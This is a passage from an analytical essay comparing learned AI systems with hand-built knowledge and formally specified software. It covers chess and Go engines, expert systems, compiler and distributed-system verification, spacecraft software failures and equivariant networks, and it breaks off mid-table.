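This is the pattern that Sutton describes, measured in a single experiment. The statistical system's assumptions, such as that a sentence can be translated in short phrases, helped while text was scarce and held it back once there was more. But Koehn and Knowles also tested the systems on kinds of text missing from their training data, such as medical documents for a system trained on legal text. There the neural system often wrote fluent sentences that had little to do with the original. A reader who doesn't know the source language can't notice such an error, whereas the broken grammar of an older system is at least some warning.

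### Images

Before 2012, most image recognition systems worked in two stages. First, a program described each small patch of an image using features that researchers had designed. In SIFT, a popular set of features, these were mostly the directions in which brightness changes. In the second stage, the only one that used training, the computer learned to tell categories apart using those descriptions.

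In the 2012 ImageNet competition, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among a system's top five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network that learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled images. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry that used hand-made features. Some of the networks in the winning entry were trained on extra images, but the team's entry without extra images had an error rate of 16.4%, so they hardly affect the comparison.

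The winning network still contained human design. Krizhevsky and colleagues used convolution and trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, so the network learned to label a mirrored dog as a dog. They removed detailed knowledge of what to look for in a patch but kept a few general facts about images.

### Go

Go is the cleanest case because one company, DeepMind, built both AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero within two years. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to predict moves from 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing itself. Its designers also gave it hand-made inputs, including whether a stone could escape a common type of capture. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random play and took only the stones on the board as input. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version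 that had played Lee.

Part of this was due to a better network that DeepMind's researchers had designed, rather than to dropping human knowledge. They measured a gain of about 600 points on Elo, the chess rating scale, from a newer type of layer, and another 600 from merging two separate networks into one. To isolate the effect of the human games, they also trained the new network on those games. That version started out stronger and always predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught version overtook it in playing strength within a day, so the human games did become a handicap, at least for this network.

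AlphaGo Zero still contained knowledge of the game's symmetry. Rotating or mirroring a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, so the designers trained the network on all eight versions of each position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the next system, AlphaZero, which left this out because chess has no such symmetry. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. The built-in symmetry was evidently not essential, though the systems differed in other ways too, and AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialised chips.

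### Chess before 2017

A traditional chess program has two parts. The evaluation gives any position a score, usually in units of a pawn, and the search looks ahead through possible moves to find the one that leads to the best score against good replies. Most programs use alpha-beta search, which saves time by skipping moves that cannot affect the final choice. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's best reply leaves White ahead by 0.3 pawns. After B, the first reply the program checks leaves White behind by one pawn. Black can choose that reply, so B is worse than A, and the program can skip the other replies to B.

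IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in 1997. Sutton presents this as the victory of massive search over researchers who wanted to use human understanding of chess. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine's 480 special chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the match. But its evaluation also recognised more than 8,000 hand-designed features, such as trapped pieces, king safety and a rook on the seventh rank.

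Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Afterwards the team decided that the search was good enough and spent "the vast majority" of its time on the evaluation. Some new features dealt with problems that had appeared against Kasparov or in practice games with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also more than doubled the number of chips, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from speed. Still, it seems wrong to count Deep Blue simply as a defeat for hand-built knowledge.

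Adding knowledge this way was becoming difficult. The features were part of the chips' circuits, so the team could change their weights but not add new features. It was also hard to decide how much each of the 8,000 features should count, which is why Campbell and colleagues call them an "embarrassment of riches". Training is good at setting thousands of numbers like these.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

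AlphaZero has no hand-written evaluation. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, v. The search plays out many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions and have had few visits so far. After each game, the computer adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

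Here z is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. It trains the network to predict those shares without the slow search, so that the next search starts from a better guess. The last term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, small.

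Although nothing in this formula is about chess, after four hours of training AlphaZero was stronger than the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free program that was among the best in the world. Fully trained, it won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so the network's better evaluations more than made up for a search almost 900 times slower.

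Many chess programmers objected that Stockfish had little memory and exactly one minute for every move. DeepMind addressed most of these objections in 2018 with a 1,000-game match at normal tournament speeds, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

Although the method was general, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. Here a simple objective let people train systems for a wide choice of tasks, but no single system could do a wider range of tasks than Deep Blue.

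Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero, an open version of AlphaZero. It beat Stockfish 106–94 in a 2020 match, according to Chess.com's *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. A few months later, it lost to Stockfish in another championship. At that point the two approaches were about equally strong.

Stockfish's developers then combined them in August 2020 by adding a small neural network, NNUE, that scores positions inside the existing alpha-beta search. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can update part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. As Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains, the network learned from the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. At first those scores came from the hand-written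 evaluation, so the network was in effect trained by the evaluation it later replaced.

To compare these changes, one can use Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

| Comparison | Lead in Elo points | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero over the 2016 Stockfish, in the first match | about 100 | 64% |
| Stockfish's first network over its hand-written evaluation, 2020 | 93 | 63% |
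| Its later network over the hand-written evaluation, 2023 | about 250 | 81% |
| Stockfish 19 over Stockfish 18, 2026 | up to 44 | 56% |

For a while, a mixture did best. The Chess Programming Wiki records that Stockfish gained another 20 points in August 2020 by using the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material and the faster hand-written evaluation otherwise. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. Version 16.1 was the first release without it. Part of the 250-point gap is probably because people had stopped improving the old evaluation, but its history is what Sutton would predict.

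Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, with many refinements that people designed and tested, and it is still the strongest program. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it beat Reckless 59–41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship season that ended in April 2026. Reckless is a newer program that also puts a small network inside an alpha-beta search. Leela, the closest relative of AlphaZero, did not reach that final and had lost the previous one to Stockfish 57.5–42.5.

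Some hand-made features have come back as inputs to the network. The developers of PlentyChess, another program, introduced "threat inputs", which record which pieces attack which others. The forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026) lists Stockfish and Reckless among the programs that have since adopted them. For version 19, released in September 2026, Stockfish's developers removed redundant threat features, added features for pairs of pawns, and trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. People thus choose the network's inputs and how the program searches, and training sets how much each feature counts.

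### Expert systems

The most ambitious attempt to build in human knowledge was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. Some of these systems worked well, though people often remember them as failures.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. One rule was that if an organism is rod-shaped, does not need oxygen and reacts to a certain stain in a certain way, there is some evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. In a 1979 study by Victor Yu and colleagues, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had prescribed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. MYCIN led the best of the five by two ratings out of 80,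 so it was about as good as an expert. The low scores overall mean that the experts often disagreed with each other.

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, partly because they had to spend about half an hour typing answers to its questions. XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was a commercial success. Digital's customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how to assemble it. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and the company estimated that it saved $25 million a year.

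However, the company kept bringing out new parts. In 1987 Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON had about 6,200 rules and that around half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week, and each change could interfere with other rules. XCON stayed reliable under distribution shift because people kept updating its rules, and this work grew with the number of products.

Douglas Lenat tried to overcome the narrowness with Cyc. From 1984 on, his team entered common knowledge by hand, such as the fact that people stay dead once they die. They hoped that a program with enough of this knowledge could learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated in 1986 that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and facts. It found some specialised commercial uses but never became the general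 system Lenat had planned.

All three systems were limited more by how much they covered than by how reliable they were, although the two are connected. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, gave MYCIN the case of a patient with cholera, and it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration first. MYCIN had no rules about dehydration, and none for recognising that the case was outside its knowledge. A compiler, by contrast, rejects a program that breaks the rules of the language.

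Expert systems are thus weak evidence about engineering to a specification. MYCIN's rules described a method of choosing drugs. Nobody had separately and precisely stated what the right treatment was, and the specialists' disagreements suggest that nobody could have. XCON came closer to having a specification, since people can check whether a computer's parts fit together, and it was also the most dependable of the three.

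### Brooks's reply to Sutton

A week after Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that the successes still relied on human ingenuity, applied in a different place. His first example is convolution, which builds into a network the fact that objects can appear anywhere in an image. A network could perhaps learn this from data, but Brooks thought that training it would then take many orders of magnitude more computation. For most problems, people also have to design a suitable network and a way to train it.

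Human work goes into the data as well. Brooks mentions a network that classified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and they see colours as stable in different light. One could collect and label enough images for a network to learn this, but Brooks considers that "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly.

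The first point is right, and the Go and chess programs support it. The second goes too far. About 49,000 people helped label ImageNet, but none of them had to explain how they recognise a dog. Recognising a dog is far easier than writing rules for it, which is a large part of why training succeeded where hand-written features did not. Each task has also needed less design since 2019, because one type of network, the transformer, now handles text, images and speech with few changes.

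A commenter on Brooks's post pointed out that the practical difficulty is encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without also ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly does this, but hand-written translation rules did not, because real sentences constantly broke them.

Brooks's other objections are about resources. Self-driving cars of the time needed about 2,500 watts for their computers, while a human brain uses 20. Only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and chips were improving more slowly than before. Brooks concluded that a fair comparison should count all the resources each approach uses, including human ingenuity and energy. His prediction about who could afford the research has proved correct. Training kept growing despite the slower improvement in chips, because companies bought many more of them. Counting all resources does not always favour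 design by hand either. Digital, for example, rewrote half of XCON's rules every year.

### How much the history can prove

Sutton chose his cases after the results were known, and all were fields where computation had outperformed hand-built knowledge. A fair sample would include fields where it hasn't. Nobody has replaced compilers, databases or encryption with trained networks, and these are among the most widely used programs in the world. People understand speech, translate and see easily without being able to say how. The rules of chess and Go define winning exactly, but nobody knows a short method for doing it. The history is good evidence about these two kinds of task, but little evidence about tasks like sorting, where people can write down both the goal and an efficient method.

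It is also often unclear whether a winning system is a win for knowledge or for computation. Harpy and Deep Blue both relied on heavy search and a lot of expert knowledge, and Sutton counts both as wins for computation. Someone with the opposite view could count Deep Blue's 8,000 features as a win for knowledge. Stockfish is just as ambiguous today. Success also attracts researchers, so the losing approach usually stops improving once it has fallen behind, and the final gap exaggerates the original difference. Comparisons avoid these problems when the same people change one thing at a time, as DeepMind did with human games and Koehn and Knowles did with the amount of text. Those comparisons support Sutton on playing strength and translation quality.

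Nearly all of the measurements are averages, so they do not show which approach is more reliable. Stockfish, for example, can use tables that store the result of perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. With these tables it never spoils a won or drawn position that they cover, yet the developers report that they add little playing strength, because most games are decided earlier. Perfect reliability in part of the game therefore barely affects a rating. A program can also have a high rating despite serious weaknesses, and researchers have since found strange strategies with which weak players beat superhuman Go programs.

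### Whether language models fit the pattern

Much of this history pleased Sutton. He told Patel in 2025 that researchers in the early days of AI called search and learning "weak methods" because they lacked the power of human knowledge, and that the weak methods have "totally won". He suspects that language models will turn out to be on the losing side, even though they might seem to be the weak methods' greatest victory.

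Language models improve as people feed them more human text, which satisfies researchers, as building in knowledge always has. Sutton expects such text to run out, and expects language models to be overtaken by systems that learn from their own experience, by acting, observing what happens and changing as a result. According to Sutton, a language model that only predicts text has no goal in the world, and nothing that happens after it responds can correct it. On this view it resembles the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games, and a successor that learns without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did, is still to come.

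Patel replied that a system could start as a language model and then learn from experience, as companies already do when they reward models for solving mathematics problems. Models trained this way had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model may have a goal, but thought mathematics was a special case, because the consequences of mathematical assumptions can be computed, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. Sutton also said that starting with human knowledge had been possible in every earlier case but had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people get locked into their approach.

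The history does not quite support that last claim. DeepMind's researchers started with human games, beat the world's best players, and stopped using human games within two years. Stockfish's network first learned from a hand-written evaluation, and its developers later switched to a better training source. In both cases human knowledge helped at first and did not prevent later progress.

Both teams could take that next step because a computer can use the rules of a game to determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and learn from each result without a person judging it. Something similar is possible in mathematics and programming when a program can check the answer. For a translation, a legal opinion or a conversation, people still have to judge what is good, whether through the text they have written or the ratings they give. Language models may therefore outgrow human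 examples quickly in some subjects and depend on them for a long time in others.

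## How reliable specified software has been

Nobody has replaced compilers with trained networks, and each compiler is written to a detailed published standard for its programming language. If writing software to a specification makes it reliable, compilers should be reliable. Researchers have tested this by looking for bugs in compilers, and later in programs that come with a formal proof.

### Random programs for C compilers

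Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers for C, the language of most operating systems (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what such a program should output, so the researchers compile it with several compilers, run each compiled version and compare the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually identifies which compiler is at fault.

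Comparing outputs only works if each test program has exactly one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a compiler may do anything. For example, adding 1 to the largest number that fits in a signed integer is undefined, so some compilers treat "x + 1 is greater than x" as always true, even though in practice the sum can wrap around to a large negative number. Most of the work in Csmith goes into avoiding such cases. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from its variables, so that outputs are easy to compare.

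Voting would fail if several compilers made the same mistake, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often did. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because most of the bugs were in code that works on a compiler's internal representation of a program, and these representations differ greatly between compilers.

Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including several compilers that engineers use for safety-critical devices. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the project behind the compiler Clang. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a new release. One version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a comparison of 1 and 255,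 so the compiled program treated 1 as the larger number.

Many of the bugs were in the optimiser, which rewrites a program to make it faster after checking that the rewrite is safe. This check was often wrong. For example, a compiler can shorten "x equals a, or x is less than b" to "x is less than b", provided a is less than b. The LLVM compiler wrongly shortened "x equals 0, or x is less than −3" in this way, because its check treated −3 as a huge positive number. When x is 0, the original condition is true and the shortened one is false. Yang and colleagues argue that automated verification could not have caught such bugs, because nobody had written down precisely what the checks had to guarantee. The C standard specifies what a compiler must achieve overall, but not what each of its hundreds of internal steps must do.

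### A compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built together with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. Yang and colleagues found bugs in it too. Six caused wrong code, all in the front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. One of them made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of one type of processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert therefore produced an invalid instruction, which the next tool in the chain rejected.

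Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing the development version and found no wrong code, which was true of no other compiler they tested. They also never found in CompCert the kind of optimiser bugs they had found in every other compiler.

John Regehr, one of the researchers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and compared the results with those of GCC and Clang. CompCert made no errors, and GCC made one. None of the three compilers made an error on another million programs, this time with CompCert 2.1. A million runs without an error suggest, by the 3/n rule, an error rate below about three in a million on programs of this kind.

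However, Regehr had switched off the optimisers in GCC and Clang. With them on, he expected both to mistranslate a few programs in a million. CompCert optimises its output, so it produces faster programs than the other two do with their optimisers off. The comparison therefore suggests that years of testing can make a fairly simple unverified translator about as reliable as a verified one, at least on the kind of input that the tests contain. The proof was most useful for optimisation, which is the more complicated part of the translation.

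Leroy replied that Csmith had found several cases in which the new version of CompCert stopped with an internal error. This is a much less harmful failure than silently producing wrong code, because the programmer notices it immediately.

### Bugs around the verified code

A distributed system has a harder task than a compiler, which runs on one machine. Several servers must keep identical copies of some data while machines crash and messages get lost or arrive twice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code, feeding the systems corrupted files and unreliable network traffic, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

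| Location | Bugs | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new data | A crash at that moment loses the data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice | A faulty server can pass the proof check |
| Verification tools | 3 | A script overlooked the message that the proving program had crashed | Any program can pass, even one that asserts something false |

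The researchers spent over eight months looking for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. The proofs held, but some of their assumptions were false. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, while the program sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One of the 11 bugs in the first row did occur in code that a tool had generated from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of a type of memory while listing the missed requests and crashed.

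The IronFleet bug in the table shows how a specification can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter. The server does so, but its reply gets lost, so the client sends the request again. The server must recognise the repeat, or it will add 2. IronFleet's server recognised repeats by numbering each client's requests. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed the proof check.

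They also combined the specification with one for a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification did not rule out repeats, but denied that this was a bug. They said that the standard notion of correctness for such systems did not forbid repeats, and that an application could filter them out itself. They added a comment to the code explaining this. The two groups disagreed only about what a user was entitled to expect, which a proof cannot settle.

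Verification still seems to have worked where people applied it. For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems and found that 12 of the 555 concerned protocols. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many more features and have had far more users. But they give a plausible reason for the difference. A mistake in unverified code takes effect immediately, while a mistake in verified code gets through only if the specification or the tools contain a second mistake that happens to hide it.

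Nearly a decade later, a similar dispute arose over encryption software. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities that verification did not catch in two libraries from one company, nine of them in unverified code. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi's employer, Symbolic Software, reports in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) that the libraries' developer replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Even if that is right, someone who reads "formally verified" on a library's website may not realise that it applies to only part of the library.

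### Raft, a proven design with hand-written code

CompCert's proof covers the compiler's actual code, while the best-known formal work on Raft, a popular protocol for keeping copies of a database identical, covers the design. Raft's inventors published a formal specification and detailed instructions for programmers, which hundreds of groups have followed to write their own versions. Verdi contains one of the few versions with a proof of the code.

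In 2026 TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, four of which they named. All three work for Antithesis, which sells a software testing platform that their article advertises, so they have an interest in making bugs look common. But they reported the bugs to the developers and explain them in enough detail for others to check.

Their test runs three servers on a simulated network that keeps failing, while a client sends them random commands. Each server calculates a running fingerprint of all the commands it has carried out, so the fingerprints should match after the same number of commands. In one run they matched for 243 commands, and then one server carried out a different 244th command from the other two.

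The most serious bug was in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools rely on. In Raft, the servers elect a leader for each numbered term, and the leader decides the order of commands. It also sends regular "heartbeat" messages to show that it is still running. The published design assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts on the next, but HashiCorp's programmers let heartbeats skip the queue, presumably to avoid unnecessary elections. This can go wrong as follows:

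1. Server A receives some delayed votes and becomes leader for term 5, although server B has already won term 6.
2. A client sends A a command, and A starts to record it.
3. Before A finishes, a heartbeat from B arrives and changes A's term number to 6.
4. A labels the command "term 6" and sends it to the other servers, as if A were the leader for that term.
5. B sends out a different command for the same position, also labelled "term 6".

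The labels are identical, so the servers can't determine which command is genuine, and their copies of the data diverge. The design is correct if servers handle one message at a time, but the paper never states this assumption.

Two other bugs in HashiCorp Raft involved features that the formal specification leaves out. The first feature lets a leader hand over to another server. If an election interrupted the handover, the old leader could win a later election and then reject every request until someone restarted it. The second brings a server up to date by sending it a copy of the current data. The programmers had skipped a step in the written instructions, so the server could keep requesting the same copy forever.

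Lim and colleagues admit that it is hard to know how much harm such bugs do. Their simulator produces faults far more often than most real networks do, so their results are evidence that the bugs exist but don't measure how often users encounter them.

### When the requirements are wrong

A program can meet its requirements perfectly and still fail because the requirements are wrong. Such software, as Leveson puts it in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, "reliably performs the wrong function". She studied five losses from the 1990s, one of them a temporary loss of contact. She concluded that in all of them, except perhaps one that began with a typing error, the software did what its designers intended but the requirements were wrong.

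The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors briefly gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software was supposed to guard against premature signals, but its requirements didn't cover this one, and the programmers didn't allow for it. The most likely explanation of the lander's loss is that the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

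In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4 and stored the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format with a fixed maximum. The Ariane 4 could never reach that maximum, but the Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. When the value exceeded the maximum, the main guidance computer shut itself down, which its designers had intended it to do after a hardware fault. The backup ran the same software and also shut down. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. This is distribution shift in a system with no trained parts, and the software's good record on the Ariane 4 was no evidence that it would work on a different rocket.

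Leveson's conclusion fits some of the five cases better than others. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a program on the ground produced data in imperial instead of metric units. Its developers said the specification required metric units, in which case the program failed to meet it. But according to another account that Leveson cites, no one had specified the units.

Robyn Lutz found the same pattern in 1993 in a larger set of errors, which engineers had caught in late testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to Colyer's (2017) summary of the study, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had serious effects. Most errors in what the software did came from programmers misunderstanding the requirements or not knowing about them, and nearly half of the dangerous errors of this kind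 involved a missing requirement. Errors in how components fitted together came mostly from poor communication between teams. Less dangerous errors more often began later, in the design.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in spacecraft and aircraft. In 40% of them, the software lacked code for a situation that nobody had anticipated or written a requirement for. Only 16% were traditional programming errors, and none came from a compiler, although testing with Csmith has found bugs in compilers. In 85% of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so a backup that takes over only after a crash would not have helped in those cases.

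These studies don't show that programming errors are rare in general. Aerospace companies test their code unusually thoroughly, which removes many ordinary mistakes before launch and leaves the ones nobody thought to test for. Prokop's categories also depend on judgements made in hindsight, when it is easy to see what code was missing. But the studies suggest that in the most carefully built software, better proofs of the code would prevent only some of the remaining accidents. Lutz's recommendations included formal specifications, partly because vague requirements were associated with dangerous errors. Writing "guard against premature signals" in a formal language would at least have forced the Mars Polar Lander team to define a premature signal.

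### The cost of a proof

The proof of seL4 is the best-documented proof of a working system. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. According to *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, the first proof in 2009 covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the start-up code and 600 lines in a lower-level language. The group found 16 bugs through testing and student projects before verification began in earnest, and another 144 during verification. This is good evidence that the proof improved the code, though the early testing was probably less thorough than a commercial product's.

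The whole seL4 project, including design, research and new tools, took about 25 person-years. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on the blog microkerneldude, Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, writes that the proof itself took 11 person-years and 165,000 hand-written lines for about 8,500 lines of code. That is about 19 lines of proof for every line of code, and three or four verified lines of code per person per working day.

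Formal verification can be cheaper than conventional certification for software that needs a high level of certification anyway. Trustworthy Systems puts the cost of formally verified software at $200 to $400 per line, compared with a rule of thumb of $1,000 for conventional certification at a high level. Heiser estimated in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that verified software still cost two to three times as much as ordinary software. All these figures come from people who promote formal verification.

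Larger systems are harder to verify than these costs per line suggest. Heiser cites research by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, who found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, so doubling the specification quadruples the proof's length. This makes sense because a proof often has to show that no part of the program can disturb something another part relies on, and the number of pairs of parts grows with the square of the number of parts.

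Dividing a system into ten independent modules would reduce the total proof effort to about a tenth, since each module would need a hundredth of the original proof. In seL4, however, almost everything depends on everything else. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. Even if effort grew only in proportion to size, verifying ten million lines at seL4's rate would take about 13,000 person-years.

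Someone also has to keep the proof up to date. Yang and colleagues noted that few compiler developers have the skills to add a feature to CompCert together with its proof, and that in 2011 it still lacked some useful parts of C. Much of this work may come to need less human effort, since AI systems can now write such proofs for existing software, as in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026). People would still have to decide what the specification should require.

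A proof may find few new bugs in code already in good condition. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports on a large effort to verify the basic code that comes with Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. The effort has uncovered no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, though it did reveal missing safety warnings and incorrect documentation. The benefit was a guarantee that certain kinds of error cannot occur in the verified functions, whatever the input. Such a guarantee is valuable in a pacemaker or an encryption library, where a rare failure can be disastrous or an attacker may search for the one bad input. The maker of a shopping app has little reason to pay for such a guarantee, since it can fix most bugs after customers complain.

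Most software therefore has no proof, and most of it has no complete specification either. Programmers typically start from a short description of what someone wants and decide the details as they write. The results are often unreliable. Fonseca and colleagues collected 555 bug reports for four systems in a single year, excluding minor problems. A trained model usually replaces ordinary software like this, or a person, though people who contrast dependable hand-written software with erratic trained models tend to think of something like CompCert or a flight controller.

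## Experiments on whether built-in structure helps as training grows

Designers can guarantee some of a large trained network's behavior by building a known fact into its architecture, although nobody has a proof of everything the network will do. Sutton's thesis implies that this helps while computation is scarce and stops helping as computation becomes plentiful. Researchers have tested this by training networks with and without the built-in fact at several scales. Most used the symmetries of physics, which people can state exactly.

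### Equivariance

Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule from the atoms' positions. If someone rotates the molecule, the true forces rotate with it. A network f is equivariant under rotation if its predictions do the same, for every input x and every rotation R:

$$f(Rx) = R\,f(x)$$

The molecule's energy has no direction, so the predicted energy should simply stay the same, which is called invariance.

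Laws of physics have this property. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the example of Newton's second law, in which acceleration is the sum of the forces divided by the mass. Rotating every force and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then rotating the sum. Standard networks don't have this property. For example, many of them replace negative numbers with zero at some step. That step leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged, but if the arrow is first rotated by 180 degrees to (−1, −1), the step turns it into (0, 0). A standard network therefore has to learn the same physics again for many orientations.

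A designer can guarantee equivariance by limiting what the network is able to compute. In a very simple version, the predicted force on atom i is

$$F_i = \sum_j w(d_{ij})\,(x_j - x_i)$$

where x_j − x_i is the arrow from atom i to atom j, d_ij is its length, and w is a function that training adjusts. A rotation turns every arrow but changes no length, so the weights stay the same and the sum rotates with the molecule. This is true for any w, even before training. As Lippmann and Hamprecht point out, the guarantee also covers inputs unlike anything in the training data, so it survives distribution shift. But it only guarantees consistency. An equivariant network can still predict the wrong force, in which case it makes the same mistake in every orientation.

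This version is too simple for real chemistry, because the force between two atoms also depends on where their neighbours are. Better architectures use angles as well as distances, or represent each atom with vectors and more detailed directional information that pass from one layer to the next.

The alternative is to keep the architecture unchanged and train on randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This is data augmentation, which Krizhevsky and colleagues did with mirrored photographs. It encourages equivariance but does not guarantee it.

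### Four architectures for predicting forces

Chemists want networks that predict forces because the usual quantum-mechanical calculation is slow. The time it takes typically grows with the cube of the system's size, according to *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025), so a molecule with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long. Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of about 100 million such calculations, made large training experiments possible. In October 2025, two groups used it to study built-in symmetry and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

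Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of message-passing network on 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. These networks repeatedly update their representation of each atom using information from nearby atoms. The researchers trained each kind in many sizes, found the lowest error any size reached at each amount of computation, and fitted a scaling law to those points.

| Network | Built-in geometry | γ | Error left after 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve the error |
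|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 72% | 132 times |
| EGNN | Arrows, weighted by distances | 0.173 | 67% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% | 15 times |
| eSEN | Detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 40% | 5.6 times |

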